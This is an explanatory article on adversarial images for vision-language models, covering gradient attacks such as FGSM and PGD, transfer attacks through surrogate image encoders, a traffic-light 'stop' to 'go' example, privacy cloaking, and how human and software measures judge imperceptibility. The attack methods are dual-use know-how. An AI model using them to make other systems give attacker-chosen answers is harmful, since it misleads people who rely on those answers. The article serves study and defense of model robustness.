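# Adversarial Images That Look Natural to People but Change What Vision-Language Models Say

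## How a small change to an image changes a model's answer

An adversarial image is a picture that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong answer about it. The alteration can be so slight that a person sees an ordinary photograph. Researchers first studied such images on classifiers, which sort a picture into one of a fixed list of categories, and now also study them on vision-language models (VLMs), which take an image and some text and answer in text. A classifier can only pick a wrong label from its list, but a VLM can produce any sentence. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) by Zini, Addad and Kapusta, a VLM describes a lightly altered photograph of a military tank as an ambulance.

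The work on classifiers goes back to Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013). In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, they took photographs that the classifier AlexNet labelled correctly and computed a barely visible change to each one that made AlexNet label it "ostrich". In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) offered a simple explanation and a much faster way to compute the changes. The starting point for large VLMs is AttackVLM, which Zhao, Pang and colleagues (2023) presented in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Large Vision-Language Models*. Later attacks have largely kept its main idea.

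### From pixels to words

Most VLMs have three parts. An image encoder divides the picture into small patches and computes a vector (a list of numbers) for each. A projector, usually a very small network, converts these vectors into the format that the language model uses for words. The language model then writes the answer. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, treats the open-source model LLaVA as the minimal version of this design. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced the first LLaVA, whose projector was a single matrix. In the next version, LLaVA-1.5, an image becomes 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, and the projector converts each vector to 5,120 numbers, the length of a word vector in that language model (*X-LLaVA*, 2024). The language model processes the image vectors together with the vectors of the user's question. In Qwen 2.5 VL, according to *A failure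 of Imagination* (2026), the patch vectors sit in the context "like the embedding of any other token" (a token is a word or part of one).

Newer models connect the image encoder to the language model in a slightly more complicated way. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a projector that merges each 2×2 block of image features into one token, and a mechanism that also feeds vectors from several encoder layers into the language model. Everything the language model receives about the image still comes from the encoder.

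The encoder is a good target because, in these designs, it processes the image without using the user's question. An altered image therefore yields the same altered vectors whatever the user asks, and those vectors stay in the context for the rest of the conversation. Zhao and colleagues saw this with MiniGPT-4, an early open VLM. Their altered image led the model to give answers about a robot playing in a field, and the effect carried over to follow-up questions.

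Attacking the encoder alone also takes little compute, because an attacker who has the encoder doesn't need to run the language model. In the four open VLMs that Zini and colleagues tested, the encoder held between 1.6% and 18% of the parameters. Its share shrinks as the language model grows. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model uses the same encoder as the 3-billion-parameter one, but in the larger model the encoder holds only 0.9% of the parameters.

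### The perturbation and its budget

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue at every pixel. If x is the original image, the altered image is x + δ, where δ, the perturbation, is the value-by-value difference between the two.

Researchers usually limit δ by its largest entry:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

The expression on the left is the ℓ∞ norm (the biggest change to any single value, up or down), and ε is the perturbation budget. With ε = 8, a value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and every value in the picture can change at once. Zhao and colleagues used ε = 8 and described it as the most common setting in the literature. Many papers rescale the values to run from 0 to 1, which makes the same budget 8/255, or about 0.031. The smallest budget Zini and colleagues tested was 0.05, or about 13 on the 0–255 scale.

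The other common measure is the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It measures the total amount of change and depends little on how that change is spread. On the 0-to-1 scale, turning one black pixel white gives an ℓ2 norm of 1.7, and moving all 150,528 values by 8/255 gives 12.2. The ℓ∞ norm reverses the order, giving 1 for the single pixel and 8/255 for the whole picture. Neither norm measures what a person notices. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) uses the ℓ∞ limit and leaves fuller notions of perceptual similarity to future research.

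An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives a particular answer the attacker chose. Szegedy and colleagues used a targeted attack when they looked for the smallest ℓ2 change to an image that would make a model give it a chosen label.

Targeted attacks are far harder than untargeted ones. At a budget of about 13, Zini and colleagues succeeded at least 93% of the time on all four models when any wrong description would do, but between 2% and 41% of the time when the description had to match a second image. They paired the images at random, so a typical task was to make a model describe a dog in a meadow as a bedside lamp. Part of the gap comes from the scoring. A separate language model compared the descriptions, and the untargeted test counted any difference in content that it found as a success.

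### Why tiny changes add up

It seems odd that a change of 8 steps in 255 could matter so much. Goodfellow and colleagues explained it with the simplest possible model, one that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. If w is the list of weights, the altered image scores

w·(x + δ) = w·x + w·δ

and the attacker wants w·δ to be as large as possible. The best choice within the budget is to raise every value with a positive weight by ε and to lower every value with a negative weight by ε. Each value then contributes a small amount in the same direction, and nothing cancels.

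If every weight has size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the aligned changes move the score by 0.01 × 8/255 × 150,528, or about 47. If each change keeps its size but goes up or down at random, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift (one standard deviation) is 0.01 × 8/255 × √150,528, or about 0.12. The aligned changes therefore move the score almost 400 times as far with the same budget. The gap is wider for larger images, because doubling the width and height quadruples the aligned shift but only doubles the random one.

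Experiments on handwritten digits fit this account. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a model of this simple kind to tell 3s from 7s, and it misclassified 1.6% of clean images. Aligned changes of a quarter of the brightness range, far more than ε = 8, raised the error rate to 99%. Szegedy and colleagues had already found that half of the digits were still classified correctly after random noise made them barely readable. Computed changes a small fraction as strong caused every digit to be misclassified.

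Deep networks are not simple weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to hold. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested this assumption directly and found that a clean image and its adversarial version lie in different linear pieces of the network, with more bends along the adversarial direction than along a random one. The weighted-sum example therefore gives a good reason why many small coordinated changes have more effect than random ones, but it does not fully explain why real networks fail.

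### Searching for the change

A deep network has no single list of weights for the attacker to follow, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. The attacker first picks a loss, which measures how wrong the model's output is. For each of the image's 150,528 values, the gradient gives the direction and rate at which the loss would change if that value increased slightly. Backpropagation, which developers also use to train networks, computes the whole gradient at once.

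The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues takes one step: it moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. With one such step they changed the label that GoogLeNet, another classifier, gave to a photograph, at a budget equal to the smallest difference that an 8-bit image can store. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. In the form that Mądry and colleagues give, each step is

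xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)) )

Here xₜ is the image after t steps, ∇L is the gradient of the loss, and α is the step size. The projection Π moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) notes that attackers also clip the result to the valid range from 0 to 255. In a targeted attack, the loss measures the distance from the output the attacker wants, and the plus sign becomes a minus.

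PGD isn't guaranteed to find the image within the budget that raises the loss most. But when Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images, the runs for each image ended at nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no gradient-based attack would do much better. They did not prove this, and their evidence came from classifiers of small images.

NVIDIA's *Updating Classifier Evasion for Vision Language Models* describes an attack on the open model PaliGemma 2, which is given a photograph of a red traffic light and the question "should I stop or go?". The attack changes the image in steps, using a loss that compares the model's internal scores for the two words. After 4 steps, "stop" still led by 13.1 to 11.8. After 8 steps, "go" led by 13.3 to 9.1, and after 20, by 13.7 to 5.6. The same procedure could also make the model answer "eject", which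 the designer of a stop-or-go system may not have planned for.

### With and without access to the model

NVIDIA's example is a white-box attack because it needs the model's weights to compute gradients. The companies behind the best-known commercial VLMs do not release the weights, so outsiders can only use black-box attacks. The US standards institute NIST (2025) makes the same distinction in its taxonomy of attacks.

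In one kind of black-box attack, the attacker repeatedly queries the model with slightly different images and estimates the gradient from how the answers change. Zhao and colleagues used 100 queries for each estimate. In the other kind, the transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on accessible models, called surrogates, and then shows the finished image to the target model.

An image altered to fool one network can also fool another because different networks share weaknesses, as Szegedy and colleagues noticed early on. They altered images of digits until one network misclassified all of them, and a second, smaller network then misclassified 20.3% of the same images. Random noise with a larger average size caused no errors in the second network.

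AttackVLM applies this to VLMs through the image encoder. The attacker starts from a sentence that the VLM should produce and has a text-to-image generator draw a picture of it. PGD then looks for a perturbation of the original photograph that solves

maximise f(x + δ) · f(x_target), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f is the surrogate encoder and x_target is the generated picture. An encoder's output for an image is its embedding, and the product in the formula is large when two embeddings point the same way. So the altered photograph keeps nearly the same pixels but lands close to the target picture in the space of embeddings. If the VLM's own encoder resembles the surrogate, its language model receives vectors that belong to the wrong picture. Nothing of the target has to be visible for this to work. Zhao and colleagues amplified their perturbations tenfold and found no recognisable trace of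 the target content.

The researchers also tried the more obvious objective of matching the altered image to the embedding of the target sentence. This did much better than matching to a picture on the surrogate models, but worse on VLMs that the attack had not used. With MiniGPT-4, the similarity between the model's answer and the target sentence was 0.417 for clean images, 0.443 after matching to text and 0.522 after matching to a picture. The perturbation probably overfit to quirks of the surrogate that other models don't share.

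Even the better objective worked unevenly across models. On LLaVA, it raised the score only from 0.388 to 0.400. When the attackers also queried the model, the score reached 0.542. Transfer has improved a great deal since then. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports targeted success on closed commercial models, including a 60% success rate on GPT-6 Astra.

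### The same technique as protection

People may alter their own images for privacy. Someone who posts a holiday photograph may want friends to see it without a VLM working out where they were standing. *VIP* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbations to hide a chosen region of a picture. The method reduces the weight that the encoder gives to the patches in that region, so that little information about them reaches the language model. Three open VLMs detected the hidden object up to 98% less often, while their descriptions of the whole image stayed similar. The main tests set no limit on the norm of δ, so we can infer little from them about how well the method would work under a tight limit.

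Stopping VLMs from inferring where a photograph was taken has become the most active use of these perturbations. Liu, Qin and colleagues (2025) designed *GeoShield* for this purpose because earlier methods often did poorly on high-resolution images and when only small changes were allowed. *GeoCloak* (2026) combines perturbations with edits to revealing details that people easily overlook, such as street signs.

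So far, altering a photograph has only partly stopped models from working out where it was taken. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (2026) used an image-generating model to alter photographs to suggest a false location. When the false location was in China, the share of guesses within 25 km of the true place dropped from 57% to 17% for GPT-5 and from 50% to 8% for Claude Opus 4.5. The share within 750 km didn't drop for either model, so the alterations made the neighbourhood harder to identify but not the region.

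## What it means for an altered image to go unnoticed

Papers on adversarial images often call a change "imperceptible", but the word has quite different meanings across papers. In some, it means that people can't tell the altered picture from the original when they see both. In others, it means that the picture looks like a normal photograph, or only that people still recognise what it shows. Göpfert, Artelt and colleagues pointed out in *Adversarial attacks hidden in plain sight* (2020) that the field has no commonly accepted rigorous definition of an adversarial example.

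Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, separated several of these meanings by what an attacker may do to an image. If a change has to be indistinguishable, a person must not be able to detect it even when comparing the image with the original. If it only has to preserve content, it can be obvious, as long as the content stays recognizable. For example, a picture of a particular person must still clearly show that person. A non-suspicious input only has to pass for a real one. Whether it does depends on whether the viewer is looking for alterations, judging how natural the picture looks, or busy with something else, so each of these situations needs its own experiment.

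### Five claims and their tests

| Claim | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| People see no difference beside the original | Show the original next to either the altered image or an exact copy, and ask whether the two are the same | People report a difference no more often for altered images than for exact copies |
| People can't pick the image out when they see it alone | Warn people about alterations, show altered and clean images one at a time, and ask which are altered | People answer "altered" equally often for both |
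| The image looks like an unedited photograph | Ask people who haven't seen the original how real or natural the image looks | Ratings match those of unedited photographs |
| People still name the same content | Ask people what the altered and clean versions show | The answers agree |
| A busy viewer doesn't become suspicious | Give people another task that involves the images, don't mention tampering, and ask afterwards what they noticed | Suspicion is no more common than among people who did the task with clean images |

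The side-by-side test needs to include pairs of exact copies because some people will report a difference where none exists. Göpfert and colleagues showed 35 people 240 pairs of images for five seconds each. A third of the pairs were exact copies, a third included an image from a standard attack, and the rest included an image from a new attack that puts its changes where the picture already has a lot of detail. People almost always called the exact copies identical. They called the pairs from the new attack identical more than half the time, but less often than the exact copies, a difference the researchers found to be statistically significant. Viewers therefore did notice some of the changes, although the researchers concluded that people don't perceive these images as different from the originals.

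Whether people notice an alteration also depends on how they view the image. In *SSTA* (2023), which describes another attack, people had 100 seconds to judge each image and could zoom in as far as they liked. They could easily notice changes under those conditions that they would miss in five seconds.

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) reports a survey in which 330 people each judged 50 bird images one at a time. They first saw examples of clean and altered images, including one with a budget of only ε = 1, so that they knew how faint a change could be. The 50 images were ten photographs in five versions each, one clean and four altered at different budgets. People therefore had some chance to compare versions from memory, which makes the test a little easier than judging a picture they have never seen.

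Other tests measure whether people think an altered image looks natural. *Adversarial Camouflage* (2020) describes an attack that disguises large changes as ordinary-looking styles. In its viewing study, 130 people saw altered images one at a time and decided whether each was "natural and realistic". They judged 80.7% of the camouflaged images to be so, compared with 19.0% of the images with a conspicuous adversarial patch. The reported scores cover only altered images, so it's hard to know how good 80.7% is. People might call 98% of ordinary photographs natural, or only 80%.

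The oldest of these questions is whether people still name the same content. For *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), researchers showed original and altered handwritten digits to 349 people recruited online, to check that they still read the altered ones correctly. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a more exhaustive check, in which three members of the research group each labelled 2,629 attacked images that had fooled their best classifier, along with the clean versions. They were looking for attacked images that people could no longer label correctly, since a model that answers "cat" hasn't made a mistake if people also see a cat in what used to be a picture of a dog.

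Kelly, Flanery and Chamon (2024), in *Image Scaling Attack Simulation*, came closest to testing a busy viewer. They used pictures that turn into different pictures when software shrinks them, so that a person sees a dog and the model receives a cat. They asked 78 people with a background in computing to work out why a model that sorts cats from dogs was performing badly. Every image the participants saw had been altered by an exaggerated version of the attack, which left visible dots. Most suspected the training images, but only two wrote that someone had tampered with the pictures, and five mentioned noise. After the researchers explained the attack, 48.7% said they had considered the possibility of one. Far fewer had written anything of the kind beforehand, so what people say after an explanation is a poor guide to what they suspected before it.

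### Where the claims come apart

If someone recolours a red car blue in a photograph, the change is obvious to anyone who compares the two images. People who see only the altered one may take it for an ordinary photograph of a blue car, and they will still say that it shows a car. Whether the content has stayed the same depends on what the user asks. A classifier should still label the image "car", but a vision-language model asked about the colour should now answer "blue". An experiment on these models therefore has to specify which details of a description should stay the same after the change.

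Göpfert and colleagues observed that standard attacks leave visible patterns in uniform areas of an image, and that people soon learn to recognise these patterns after looking at a number of examples. Faint grain in a clear blue sky, for example, is visible beside the original, and a trained checker may find it without the original. Someone scrolling through holiday photographs would probably attribute it to the camera or to compression, if they noticed it at all.

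A viewer can see a change clearly without becoming suspicious. A printed sticker on a road sign, for example, changes what a photograph shows without any editing. Anyone who compares the picture with one of the bare sign will see the sticker immediately. A passer-by may see it just as clearly but think nothing of it, because stickers on signs are common.

People can notice that an image has been altered and still recognize what it shows. In *SSTA*, people spotted the change in more than 90% of their judgements of images from an older attack called stAdv, but the paper notes that these images didn't stop people from identifying the objects. Conversely, if an attack replaced a dog with a convincing wolf, the photograph would still look natural but would no longer show a dog.

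The wording of the question may matter as much as the image. In *Adversarial Camouflage*, people called 77.3% of the images from an attack labelled PGD-16 "natural and realistic" (the 16 is presumably the budget). In the bird survey, where people knew to look for perturbations, they flagged more than 80% of the images at ε = 8, half that budget. The pictures and participants differed, so this isn't a controlled comparison, but the results fit the idea that a picture can look natural to people who would call it altered if asked to check.

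The side-by-side claim is the hardest of the five to meet. If people can't find a difference with the original in front of them and plenty of time, they won't find one without the original, and they will name the same content in both images. An image that meets any of the other four claims may still fail this one.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

The number of altered images people catch depends on how willing they are to say "altered" as well as on what they can see, so that number alone doesn't show how well an attack hides. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study decisions based on uncertain evidence, separates these two factors.

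When an observer checks a mixture of altered and clean images, calling an altered image "altered" is a hit, and calling a clean image "altered" is a false alarm. The theory assumes that every image gives the observer some impression of tampering. The impression varies from image to image and is stronger on average for altered ones. The observer answers "altered" when it exceeds some threshold, called the criterion. A cautious observer sets a high criterion and gets few hits but also few false alarms, while a trigger-happy one gets many of both. This tendency towards one answer is response bias. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions from altered and clean images, measured in standard deviations:

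d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) = 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. In an example from *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026), an observer with 84% hits and 16% false alarms therefore has a d′ of about 2. A d′ of 0 means the observer can't tell the two kinds of image apart.

Two hypothetical observers, Ana and Ben, each check 100 altered and 100 clean photographs. Both flag 30 of the altered ones, so their hit rates are equal, but Ana flags 2 of the clean photographs and Ben flags 30.

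- Ana: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.02) = −0.52 + 2.05 = 1.53
- Ben: d′ = z(0.30) − z(0.30) = 0

Ben is guessing. Ana can see the alterations fairly well but reports one only when she is nearly certain. If she lowered her criterion to the neutral midpoint, she would have 78% hits and 22% false alarms with the same eyesight. A paper that reported only the 30% hit rate could present the images as nearly undetectable, which would be wrong for Ana.

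Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, note that factory inspectors often find fewer faulty items as their shift goes on. This is usually because their response bias changes, so a remedy aimed at declining sensitivity would fail. The response bias of someone who screens images could change in the same way, especially if every false accusation brings a complaint.

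A high hit rate is also ambiguous, because an observer who calls every image altered catches all the altered ones. If people flag 80% of altered images, their d′ is 2.1 if they also flag 10% of clean images, but only 0.8 if they flag half of them. Experimenters therefore have to show both altered and clean images and report how often people flag each kind. Wixted calls testing only one kind of item a "surprisingly common mistake".

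In the second part of their study, Kelly and colleagues explained the attack and then asked people to find the three attacked pictures among seven. On average, people marked 57.3% of the attacked pictures and 37.1% of the clean ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.5, so they could tell the two kinds apart, but only weakly. People who had just learned of the attack marked more of the attacked pictures than those who already knew about it, but they also marked more of the clean ones. A greater willingness to mark any picture would produce the same pattern, so it doesn't show that they were better at spotting the attack.

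Experimenters can avoid the criterion by using a forced-choice task, in which they show an altered and a clean image together and ask which is altered. The share of correct answers then measures sensitivity directly, as long as people don't favour one position on the screen. Guessing is right 50% of the time with two images and 33% with three. With a d′ of 1.53, Ana would be right about 86% of the time with two images. *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025) reports a three-choice test on photographs of faces, in which people found the altered image 35% of the time at ε = 4, about as often as by guessing.

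The formula for d′ assumes that the impressions from altered and clean images follow normal curves with the same spread. Stanislaw and Todorov note that researchers can test this assumption with graded ratings but not with yes/no answers. The formula also gives no usable value when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. A common fix is to count zero errors as half an error, so no false alarms in 25 clean images becomes a rate of 0.5/25, or 2%.

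### What busy viewers leave out

Response bias is a particular problem when experimenters ask a busy person whether anything looked unusual. Psychologists have long used this question to study inattentional blindness, in which people absorbed in a task fail to report something in plain view. In *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, Nartker, Firestone and colleagues (2025) ran five experiments with 25,000 participants to test how far people's answers can be trusted.

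In the first experiment, people judged which arm of a cross was longer, and on the fourth trial an unexpected red line also appeared. Afterwards, 28.6% said they had noticed nothing unusual. The researchers then told them about the line and asked which side it had been on, and 63.6% of these people chose correctly, where guessing would give 50%. In a later experiment, the researchers also asked people who had been shown no extra object whether they had noticed anything unusual. Of these, 7.2% said they had, compared with 71% of those who had been shown one. From these rates the researchers calculated a clear bias towards answering "no". Each person contributed only one critical trial, so the results describe the group and can't show what any individual saw.

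An alteration may be visible to busy people even if they don't mention it. Their silence is reasonable evidence that they didn't act on any suspicion, which is often what an attacker cares about, but it is weak evidence that the alteration would go unnoticed if they looked more closely.

### A definition based on people's ratings

Unrestricted attacks change colour, texture or content without any limit on pixel differences, so their designers can't point to a small ε as a sign of stealth. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, found that many papers on these attacks didn't evaluate how the images looked at all, and that others relied on automatic scores. They proposed a definition that people's judgements can test. It starts from an original image x that has exactly one correct label, which the model gets right. An altered version x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if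 it meets three conditions:

- People most often give x′ the same label as x.
- The model gives x′ a different label.
- |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ

The last condition, which the researchers call Δ-imperceptibility, requires the average rating of altered images to be within a tolerance Δ of the average for real ones. Here R is a person's rating of one image, from −2 for "definitely modified" to +2 for "definitely real", and E is the average. The researchers set Δ at 0.2 after seeing how much the average for real images varied in their first three experiments.

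Assuming a single correct label prevents an attacker from claiming success by pushing the model from one valid answer to another, such as from "dog" to "ball" for a photograph that shows both. The definition suits classifiers, but for a vision-language model, the second condition would need a rule for deciding when a written answer is wrong.

Δ-imperceptibility compares an altered image with real images from the same source as the original, rather than with an ideal photograph. ImageNet, the collection that Fazlija and colleagues used, contains many older pictures with low resolution, uneven lighting and artefacts that look odd to viewers today. Judged against an ideal photograph, some clean images would fail, and flaws that were there before the attack would be blamed on it. An altered image that keeps the quirks of its source passes. The same approach works for drawings or virtual-reality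 scenes, which nobody takes for photographs. Δ-imperceptibility is therefore closer to the claim that people can't pick out an altered image when they see it alone than to the claim that it looks like an unedited photograph. People might still notice the change if they saw the image beside the original, so the blue car could qualify.

However, an average can hide differences between images. If every real image scored +1, while half the altered ones scored +2 and the other half scored 0, the two averages would be identical, even though half the altered images looked less real than any of the real ones. Fazlija and colleagues recommend reporting more detailed statistics alongside the averages.

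Fazlija and colleagues also warn against concluding that people can't tell altered images from real ones because a test found no significant difference. Researchers often do this, but a study with a handful of participants will usually fail to find a significant difference even when there is a large one. Fazlija and colleagues instead use an equivalence test, which starts by assuming that the average realness ratings of altered and original images differ by more than a margin, Δ. The data must then rule out a difference that large in either direction, whether the altered images are rated less real or more real. With this test, a small study makes it harder to claim that an attack is imperceptible. None of the six attacks they tested met the standard.

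## Measuring visible change without asking people

Tests with people are slow and cost money. Fazlija and colleagues put the price of testing one attack with their protocol at about £215. Many papers therefore report scores that software computes by comparing the altered image with the original. Because these scores need the original, they can at best replace a side-by-side test.

### Pixel differences and decibels

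The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms of the difference between two images depend on how much the pixel values change and not on where the changes are. If we scrambled the pixels of the original and the altered image in the same way, both would become unrecognizable, but the norms would stay the same.

The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) expresses the ℓ2 norm in decibels (dB). If MSE is the average of the squared changes and RMSE is its square root, then

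PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(255² / MSE) = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMSE)

A higher PSNR means a smaller change. For images of the same size, PSNR and the ℓ2 norm rank changes in the same order.

A perturbation budget of ε sets a minimum PSNR. No value can change by more than ε, so the RMSE can't exceed ε, and the PSNR can't fall below 20 · log₁₀(255/ε). The PSNR equals this minimum only if every value changes by the full ε. If the changes are spread evenly over all the whole numbers from −ε to ε, the PSNR is about 4 dB higher.

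| Budget ε | Lowest possible PSNR | PSNR if changes are spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 36.1 dB | 39.9 dB |
| 8 | 30.1 dB | 34.3 dB |
| 16 | 24.0 dB | 28.6 dB |

Each doubling of the budget lowers the minimum possible PSNR by 6 dB. A budget of 8 already guarantees a PSNR of at least 30 dB, so reporting a PSNR just above 30 dB as well adds no evidence that people would miss the change.

### What the eye picks up

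Whether people see a faint pattern depends heavily on how fine it is. Vision scientists measure fineness in cycles (one light and one dark stripe) per degree of the visual field. People are most sensitive at roughly 3 to 5 cycles per degree, where they can sometimes see a pattern with less than 1% contrast. Their sensitivity drops steeply for finer patterns.

On a typical desktop monitor 60 cm away, one degree of visual angle covers about 42 pixels, so stripes one pixel wide have 21 cycles per degree and stripes five pixels wide have about 4. If an attacker adds stripes at ε = 8 to a mid-grey area, the pixel values alternate between 112 and 128, a contrast of about 14% on a standard screen. The wide stripes would be obvious and the narrow ones much fainter, although both have the same ℓ∞ norm, ℓ2 norm and PSNR. Enlarging the picture four times would bring the narrow stripes to about 5 cycles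 per degree, which is one reason zooming in helps people find alterations.

The visibility of a change also depends on what surrounds it. A busy texture makes a faint pattern of similar scale laid over it harder to see, an effect called masking. Noise that is obvious in a clear sky can disappear in grass at the same strength.

People also see fine detail much less sharply in colour than in brightness, so JPEG compression often stores colour at half the resolution of brightness in each direction. Speckle that changes only the colour is therefore harder to see than speckle that changes the brightness by a similar amount, but a norm computed on red, green and blue values doesn't account for this difference.

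Pixel measures can also give a bad score to a change that people hardly see. Shifting a photograph one pixel to the right replaces each pixel's value with its neighbour's, which can change the value by 200 where a dark roof meets a bright sky. If neighbouring values typically differ by 16, the shifted copy has a PSNR of 24 dB, as low as the worst case at ε = 16. Visible grain in the sky at ε = 8 would score better, at least 30 dB. Conversely, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) note in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* that blurring changes a picture's appearance a lot but produces only a small ℓ2 distance from the original.

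### Comparing local structure

The structural similarity index (SSIM) tries to do better by comparing small windows, often 11 by 11 pixels, instead of single values. For each window, software computes the mean μ and variance σ² of the original, the mean μ′ and variance σ′² of the altered version, and the covariance c between the two. The score is

SSIM = (2μμ′ + C₁)(2c + C₂) / [(μ² + μ′² + C₁)(σ² + σ′² + C₂)]

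The first factors in the numerator and denominator together compare average brightness, and the second factors compare contrast and pattern. C₁ and C₂ are small constants, usually 6.5 and 58.5 on the 0–255 scale, that keep the fraction stable when a window is very dark or flat. The image's score is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

SSIM partly accounts for masking, the tendency of texture to hide noise. Suppose random noise moves every pixel value up or down by 8. In a patch of sky whose values have a standard deviation of 2, the variance rises from 4 to 68 while the covariance with the original stays at about 4, so the SSIM is (8 + 58.5)/(72 + 58.5), or 0.51. In a patch of grass with a standard deviation of 40, the same calculation gives 0.98. The PSNR is 30 dB in both patches.

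But SSIM still compares pixels at the same position in each image, so it penalises small shifts. In an image of fine stripes, a one-pixel shift puts light where dark was and makes the covariance negative. *Perceptually Constrained Adversarial Attacks* (2021), which proposes SSIM as a quality measure for adversarial images, acknowledges earlier evidence that measures of this kind can't handle rotations and translations. SSIM also doesn't account for viewing distance, and many programs compute it on a greyscale copy, which removes colour changes that don't affect brightness.

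### Comparing colours

CIEDE2000 is a formula for the difference between two colours. It converts each colour into lightness, chroma (how vivid it is) and hue, takes the differences, and scales them to match how well people tell colours apart in different parts of the colour range. For example, a given difference in chroma counts for less between two vivid colours than between two greyish ones. Researchers often treat a result of around 1 as a barely noticeable difference.

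CIEDE2000 measures how different two large, uniform patches of colour look side by side under controlled lighting. Applied to a photograph one pixel at a time, it doesn't account for fineness or texture. Raising the red, green and blue values of a mid-grey patch from 120 to 128 gives a difference of about 3.1, while raising only the blue value gives about 4.5, because the patch takes on a tint. That ordering is reasonable for two painted cards but misleading for speckle one pixel wide. Blue contributes little to brightness and people see fine colour detail poorly, so they would notice the grey speckle more easily, even though its CIEDE2000 difference is smaller. The formula is still useful for attacks that recolour whole regions, and some attackers minimise it directly.

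### Comparing what a network extracts

Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity (LPIPS) compares images through a neural network that developers first trained for another task, usually classification. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run both images through the same network, such as AlexNet, and record the outputs of several layers. Early layers respond to edges and colours, later ones to larger patterns.
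2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of outputs to length 1, so that the comparison depends on the mix of features and not on their overall strength.
3. Subtract one list from the other, multiply each entry by a weight for that feature, and add up the squares.
4. Average over the positions in each layer and add up the layers.

As a formula, this is

LPIPS = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗₚ − f′ₗₚ)‖²

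Here f and f′ are the scaled outputs for the two images at layer l and position p, Nₗ is the number of positions in the layer, wₗ holds the weights, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Identical images score 0, and higher scores mean less similar images.

The weights are fitted to people's judgements. Zhang and colleagues showed people a patch of 64 by 64 pixels with two distorted versions and asked which was closer to the original. They collected 484,000 judgements on distortions that included noise, blur, shifts, compression and the output of image-processing networks. As a check, they also showed people an original and a distorted patch for one second each and asked whether the two were the same. Network features matched people's judgements much better than SSIM did, even without the fitted weights. An untrained network did much worse, so the match depends on what the network has learned.

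LPIPS is less sensitive to small shifts than pixel measures are, because its layers pool information over areas. But the people who supplied its training data mostly judged which of two visible distortions was worse, so their judgments don't establish a score below which people see no change. A score from small patches also may not carry over to a large photograph. A better classifier doesn't always give a better metric, either. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) cites evidence that the two abilities can be negatively correlated, and proposes a metric that uses no deep features.

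A more basic problem is that LPIPS relies on the kind of network that adversarial images fool. Researchers were using distances between network features as a stand-in for perceptual distance before LPIPS existed. Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that adversarial examples undermine this practice, because two images people can't tell apart may be far apart in those features. *E-LPIPS* (2019) constructed pairs that looked different to people but had a small LPIPS distance, and pairs that looked nearly the same but had a large one. It then computed LPIPS over many random transformations of the images, which made both kinds of manipulation harder.

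An LPIPS score can overstate or understate how visible an adversarial change is to people. A perturbation made to fool an image encoder may also disturb the network inside LPIPS and raise the score by more than people would see. An attacker who minimises LPIPS during the attack can get a low score partly through changes that people notice but the network barely responds to, and should check the result with a different measure or with human viewers.

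### Neither necessary nor sufficient

Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, used these errors to make a general argument against norm budgets. A budget would define perceptual similarity properly if every altered image that looks like the original were within the budget (closeness is necessary) and every image within the budget looked like the original (closeness is sufficient). They argued that neither condition holds.

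Two images can look alike even when their pixel values differ greatly. In two examples from earlier work, small rotations and shifts of 32 by 32 pixel pictures made a classifier label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. The pictures still looked much like the originals, but at least 3,010 of their 3,072 values had changed, and the largest change was at least 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ℓ2 distance was at least 15.8, about nine times the maximum under a budget of ε = 8 for an image of that size. The PSNR was therefore below 11 dB.

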